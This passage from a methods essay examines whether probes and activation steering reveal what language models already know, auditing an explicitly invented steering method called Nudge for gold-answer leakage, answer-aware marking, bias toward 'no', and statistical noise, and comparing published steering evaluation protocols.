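One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Ranking the answers by probability put three of eight pairs in the right order. The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly and ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 samples.

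Across three models, $K$ was on average 40% higher when measured with the probe than with the best output-based score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The study used gold answers in three ways. A language model graded the candidate answers against them, and the probe was trained on labelled answers to a separate set of training questions. The researchers also added the gold answer to the candidates whenever the model had not sampled it, which happened for 64% of the questions.

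To keep answers from leaking between the training and test sets, the researchers removed repeated questions and looked for facts that could leak in reverse. For example, if the training set asks whom Alice married and the answer is Bob, that may reveal the answer to a test question about whom Bob married. They therefore made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other.

Adding the gold answer changes the results much more. The table shows the average accuracy of different rules for choosing one answer from the 1,000 samples.

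| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (no choice) | 21.2% |
| Most probable answer | 22.3% |
| Probe's favourite | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the gold answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A correct answer whenever there is one | 44.3% |

The probe improved on greedy decoding by 2.5 points using only answers the model had written. The other 8.3 points required adding the gold answer to the list, and *Inside-Out* says plainly that this larger gain is inaccessible in practice. The gain is legitimate evidence about what the model knows, because the probe still has to recognise the answer, but it would be wrong to report 32.0% as the accuracy of a method.

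The probe might rank an added gold answer above the 1,000 samples because of its tidy form rather than because it is correct. The probe's correct training examples were greedy answers, while its wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which tends to produce stranger text. A good control would be to add a wrong answer in the same tidy form, such as the gold answer to another question about a manufacturer, and see how often the probe ranks it first.

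For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it. If the model does know these answers, sorting questions by six generated answers would have misclassified them all as unknown. Some of the gain that Simhi and colleagues found on "unknown" facts could come from questions like these.

### How much information the improvement took

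Another approach is to measure how much a model had to learn before it improved, since eliciting knowledge should take less information than teaching it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny part of a large model.

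*Bits That Count* (2026) measured the information directly, using the excess description length introduced earlier. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level, and in many cases a single example was enough to elicit much of a model's performance. The study also varied what models knew beforehand and found that this caused the difference. Varying prior knowledge gives better evidence than comparing tasks, which might differ in other ways.

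One example can have a large effect because it shows the model which kind of reply is wanted. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct replies, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem". A model that can already add needs only that one example to give the intended kind.

Even a small amount of information can give away the answer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model improves its response by asking a stronger one yes-or-no questions. With ten answers or fewer, it recovered 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, far more than the number of options in a multiple-choice question. The stronger model also supplies new bits for every problem, so brevity alone doesn't make this kind of help elicitation. Deciding whether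 it is elicitation requires knowing how much information arrives per test question and whether that information depends on the question's answer.

Ground-truth leakage is easier to judge for facts than for skills, because learning to add helps someone solve new sums, but learning where one person was born doesn't tell them where anyone else was. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the gains Inference-Time Intervention made from about 40 labelled questions.

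Such a gain can still come from a habit that suits the benchmark. A constant bonus for "no" is a single number that takes very few bits to specify, so judged by information alone, it would look like very efficient elicitation. Donoway and colleagues warn of a similar problem with output format, which models learn quickly early in training, and recommend scoring only the answer itself. This scoring doesn't help when the habit affects the answer, so an intervention with a low information count should also be compared with the best constant bonus.

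## A worked audit of one intervention

Nudge is an invented steering method, and its developers, auditors and results are invented too. The developers test it on 1,000 factual yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". The model gets 62.0% right without steering and 74.0% with it. The developers conclude that Nudge brings out knowledge the model already had.

### A record of every use of the gold answers

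The auditors begin by reading the code and writing down every step that uses a gold answer.

| Step | Whose answers it uses | Choices made | Possible in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the steering vector | 600 training questions, 100 of them also in the test | Thousands of fitted numbers | Yes, with labelled questions other than the ones users ask |
| Pick a layer and a full strength | All 1,000 test questions | One of 40 settings | Only with separate labelled questions |
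| Pick full or half strength for each question | Each test question | One of two, 1,000 times | No |
| Search the reply for the gold answer | Each test question | Which word in the reply counts | No |
| Count the correct answers | Each test question | None | No, but every test needs this step |

Picking one of 40 settings can leak at most 5.3 bits of information about the test answers, while picking a strength for each question can leak 1,000 bits, which is enough to reveal every answer. The per-question strength is therefore the most suspicious entry.

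The marking program counts a reply as correct if the gold answer appears anywhere in it. Steered replies sometimes contain both "yes" and "no", as in "Yes, though some experts say no", and these are marked correct whichever answer is the gold one. The unsteered model always replies with one word, so this never raises its score.

### Removing the uses one at a time

The auditors replace each illegitimate use with something a user could do:

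1. Steer every question at full strength. The published version kept whichever strength produced a reply that the marking program accepted.
2. Choose the layer and strength on 400 new questions.
3. Replace the 100 overlapping training questions with 100 new ones. Simply dropping them would also shrink the training set.
4. Count the first "yes" or "no" in a reply as the answer.

They then repeat the removals in reverse order.

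| Use removed | Gain left | Cost in this order | Cost in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (published version) | 12.0 | | |
| Strength chosen per question | 8.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Settings tuned on the test | 7.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Overlapping training questions | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer-aware marking | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Fixing the marking reduces the gain by 2.5 points when the auditors do it last, because 60 replies contain both words and 25 of those begin with the wrong one. When they fix it first, the reduction is only 0.5 points, because Nudge can still switch to the other strength, which usually gives a plain correct answer. The per-question choice of strength therefore hides most of the problem. Since the reduction depends on the order of the fixes, it would be wrong to say that answer-aware marking caused either 2.5 or 0.5 points of the gain.

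*Concorde* (2025), a study of computer processors, gives an example of the same difficulty: one component seems to matter nine times as much as another, or hardly at all, depending on which the researchers change first. It recommends Shapley values, which average a component's effect over every possible order. For Nudge, that would mean scoring all 16 combinations of the four uses, which is rarely worth the trouble because the gain left at the end is 4.0 points in any order.

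Tuning on the test questions doesn't always matter much. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares methods of collecting activations for a steering vector. With the layer and strength chosen on validation questions only, the better methods still raised steering success by 20 to 41 percentage points on new questions. Nudge's loss of 1.5 points is about what chance would produce. If the scores of the 40 settings correlate at 0.8, picking the best on 1,000 questions adds about 1.4 points on average.

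### Is the remaining gain more than noise?

After the removals, Nudge scores 66.0%. It corrects 96 of the unsteered model's answers and spoils 56. With $W$ corrected and $L$ spoiled answers out of $n$, the gain and its standard error are

$$\text{gain} = \frac{W-L}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(W+L)-\frac{(W-L)^2}{n}}$$

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula for tests of 100 questions. Here the standard error is 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 1.6 to 6.4 points, so the gain is probably real.

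This interval is *paired*, meaning it compares the two versions question by question. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions would give an interval from −0.2 to 8.2, which includes zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing because two models tend to do badly on the same questions, so taking the difference on each question cancels much of the noise.

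Related questions have the opposite effect. If the 1,000 questions were 500 pairs of paraphrases, and both versions in a pair always gave the same result, the interval would widen to between 0.6 and 7.4. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark, where many questions shared a passage.

If the developers had used only 100 questions, and Nudge had corrected 10 answers and spoiled 6, the gain would still be 4 points, but the interval would run from −3.8 to 11.8. That range includes a loss and extends nearly to the gain the developers originally claimed. With so few changed answers, an exact test is safer than the formula. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to one when fewer than 25 answers change between right and wrong. Here the exact test gives p = 0.45, so 100 questions are too few to show whether Nudge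 helps. At Nudge's rate of changed answers, detecting a true gain of 4 points 80% of the time would take about 740 questions.

When the answer is a single token, Miller suggests reducing noise without adding questions by scoring the probability that the model gives the correct token. In his example, where difficulty varies evenly across questions, this cuts the variance of a score by two thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the noise worse.

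### Cheap baselines first

Splitting accuracy by the correct answer requires no new runs. Adding a constant to the logit for "no" takes little more work, because the auditors can use saved logits. They don't need gold answers to set the constant, because they choose it so that the model answers "no" as often as it does under Nudge, 32% of the time.

| Correct answer | Unsteered | Nudge | Matched constant |
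|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 92.0% | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| No | 32.0% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| All questions | 62.0% | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Nudge helps when the answer is "no" and hurts when it is "yes". It doesn't improve the model's ability to tell the two apart, and the constant produces almost the same figures. A constant tuned on the 400 new questions scores 67.5%, which is better than Nudge.

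A small difference between two scores doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent, because the test might be too noisy to detect a real difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore sets in advance the largest difference that counts as negligible. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent effect must be noise. Nudge's auditors had set their limit at 2 points. Nudge and the matched constant differ in correctness on 70 questions, with Nudge right on 36 and the constant on 34. The interval for the difference is −1.4 to 1.8 points, which is within the limit.

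Nudge could be making the model more sceptical of claims, or just more likely to say the word "no". Reversing the questions separates these explanations. If the auditors ask "Is it a mistake to say that Olympia is the capital of Washington State?", a more sceptical model should say "yes" more often. Under Nudge, the model still says "no" more often. Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to study whether models are reluctant to act, and found that in 4 of 16 models, a preference for the word "No" explained most of the apparent reluctance.

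The next comparison is with a one-sentence prompt telling the unsteered model that some questions contain common misconceptions. This raises its score to 65.0%, three quarters of the gain, without any labels. Prompts have also done well against steering in published tests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models. No activation-steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than a prompt did without also causing more side effects. The methods steered towards 500 assorted concepts rather than correct answers, so the result applies only indirectly to truthfulness.

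For benchmarks with written answer options, the auditors would add a classifier that uses only surface features such as length. One from Namjoo and colleagues separated correct from hallucinated answers with an AUC of 0.82 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark.

### Two expensive tests that change little

The auditors compare Nudge with 199 random vectors, which they match to it by their effect on neutral text, as Luo and colleagues did in SteerCheck. None of the random vectors reaches a gain of 4 points, so p = 0.005. Nudge's direction clearly matters, but a direction that favours "no" would also beat random ones, so this result doesn't conflict with the match to the constant.

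To compare known and unknown facts, they follow Simhi and colleagues in sorting the questions by whether the unsteered model gets all, some or none of six open-ended attempts right.

| | Questions | Unsteered | Nudge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 400 | 75.0% | 79.5% | 4.5 |
| In between | 200 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 4.0 |
| Unknown | 400 | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 |

The gain is 1 point larger on known facts, as we'd expect from elicitation. But Nudge corrected 36 answers and spoiled 18 in the known group, and corrected 40 and spoiled 26 in the unknown group. With so many changes in both directions, the interval for the difference between the gains runs from −4.3 to 6.3 points. This test therefore doesn't show whether Nudge works better on known facts, even though 1,000 questions were enough to establish the overall gain. Reliably detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 930 questions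 in each group.

Even a clear difference wouldn't establish the developers' claim, because a constant bonus for "no" could also produce a larger gain on the known group. Such a bonus relies on the model already leaning towards "no" more where "no" is right, which is more likely for facts it knows.

### Published evaluation protocols

How many of Nudge's problems would a published protocol have caught? Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, ask for realistic open-ended prompts, attention to the model's probabilities, results that are comparable across behaviours, and a baseline. One of their examples shows why open-ended prompts matter. A steering vector made a model agree to a change in its programming when the question listed two options, but the model refused when they removed the options.

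Their test measures how steering changes the likelihood of a desired and an undesired continuation for each of 50 prompts. For Inference-Time Intervention, they look first at the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model did worst. There, the log-likelihood of the truthful continuations rose by 0.08 on their rescaled measure, and that of the hallucinated ones fell by 0.08. Reporting the two changes separately is useful because a vector can lower both, as their vector for short-sighted choices did.

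One step in this measure is circular. Pres and colleagues use the unsteered scores to find the worst cases, then subtract the same scores to measure the improvement. A disturbance that only scrambled the scores would tend to raise the lowest and lower the highest, and so look helpful. Running random vectors through the same steps would measure this effect, but their only baseline is the unsteered model. They also report no confidence intervals, although a quarter of 50 prompts is only about 12.

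Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, come closer to real use. They choose one steering strength on separate calibration questions and keep it for every test, which would have ruled out Nudge's per-question choice. A method then has to pass three gates:

- **Control.** The average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15, and accuracy must rise by at least 5 points. There is also a limit on how much results vary between inputs.
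- **Usefulness.** Accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness.** Under the worst of several changes to the prompt, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its original probability.

In the main results, which cover steering towards refusal, none of the eight combinations of model and method passed the first gate. Only one passed the third, and that pass means little. When Ding and colleagues encoded the questions in Base64, which writes data as strings of letters and digits, the target answer's probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48. That is 83% of the original probability, but it is about chance with two options. Any method that starts at 0.625 or below can fall to chance and still pass this gate.

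Every Base64 score listed for the hallucination and refusal tests is between 0.46 and 0.51. The models probably couldn't read the encoded questions, in which case the test provides little evidence about steering. Scoring the models without steering on the same questions would settle this.

Nudge's remaining 4-point gain would be too small to pass the first gate. The tuned constant gains 5.5 points, so it would meet the accuracy requirement even though it adds no knowledge. The gates test whether steering is strong, efficient and stable, and a crude push towards one answer can meet all three criteria.

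*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) has the newest protocol and the strictest on selection. It uses separate questions to build a vector, choose its settings and test it, and does not allow choosing again after a failure. A behavioural gain counts only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. The protocol also includes random and shuffled-label vectors. These rules would have removed three of Nudge's four leaks, all except the one in the marking.

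Raj's limits on lost capability are harder to interpret. At the strictest limit, the confidence interval must exclude a loss of more than 1 percentage point on each of three general benchmarks. Only 37.5% of the chosen settings passed both this test and the behavioural one, compared with 72.7% when the limit was 3 points. Some of those failures may be due to noise. If steering changed the correctness of 5% of answers on a 1,500-question benchmark with no net loss, the interval would still extend to −1.1 points, and the setting would fail.

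None of these three protocols compares steering with adding a constant bonus to one answer, or compares facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. This is understandable because they mostly test behaviours such as refusal, where there may be no fact to know. Narrower audits fill some of the gaps. Sun's checklist covers overlapping training questions, and the Cross-Rule Transfer test by Yuan and Vlachos would have revealed the damage on questions whose answer is "yes".

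### From results to wording

Eight points of Nudge's 12-point gain depended on gold answers that a user wouldn't have. The other 4 points are a real gain on this test, but they come from the model saying "no" more often. The same push would lower accuracy on any test where fewer than a third of the correct answers are "no". If 20% were "no", it would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

The table gives the wording that each pattern of results can support. The published version of Nudge belongs in the injection row, and the cleaned-up version in the threshold row.

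| Pattern of results | Conclusion | Permissible wording |
|---|---|---|
| The gain survives every removal and exceeds what prompts, constants and null vectors achieve. Sensitivity rises. The gain is clear on known facts and near zero on facts the model can't know. | Elicitation supported | "On questions like these, the method helps the model give answers it already encodes." |
| The gain survives every removal, but a constant matches it. One answer class improves and the other gets worse. | Threshold shift | "The method makes the model say 'no' more often, which raises accuracy on this mix of questions." |
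| Much of the gain disappears without the gold answers, or the method beats chance on facts the model can't know. | Answer injection | "The score includes help from the correct answers and doesn't measure what the model can do alone." |
| The interval includes both zero and a gain worth having, or the controls disagree. | Undecided | "The test neither establishes nor rules out a useful effect." |
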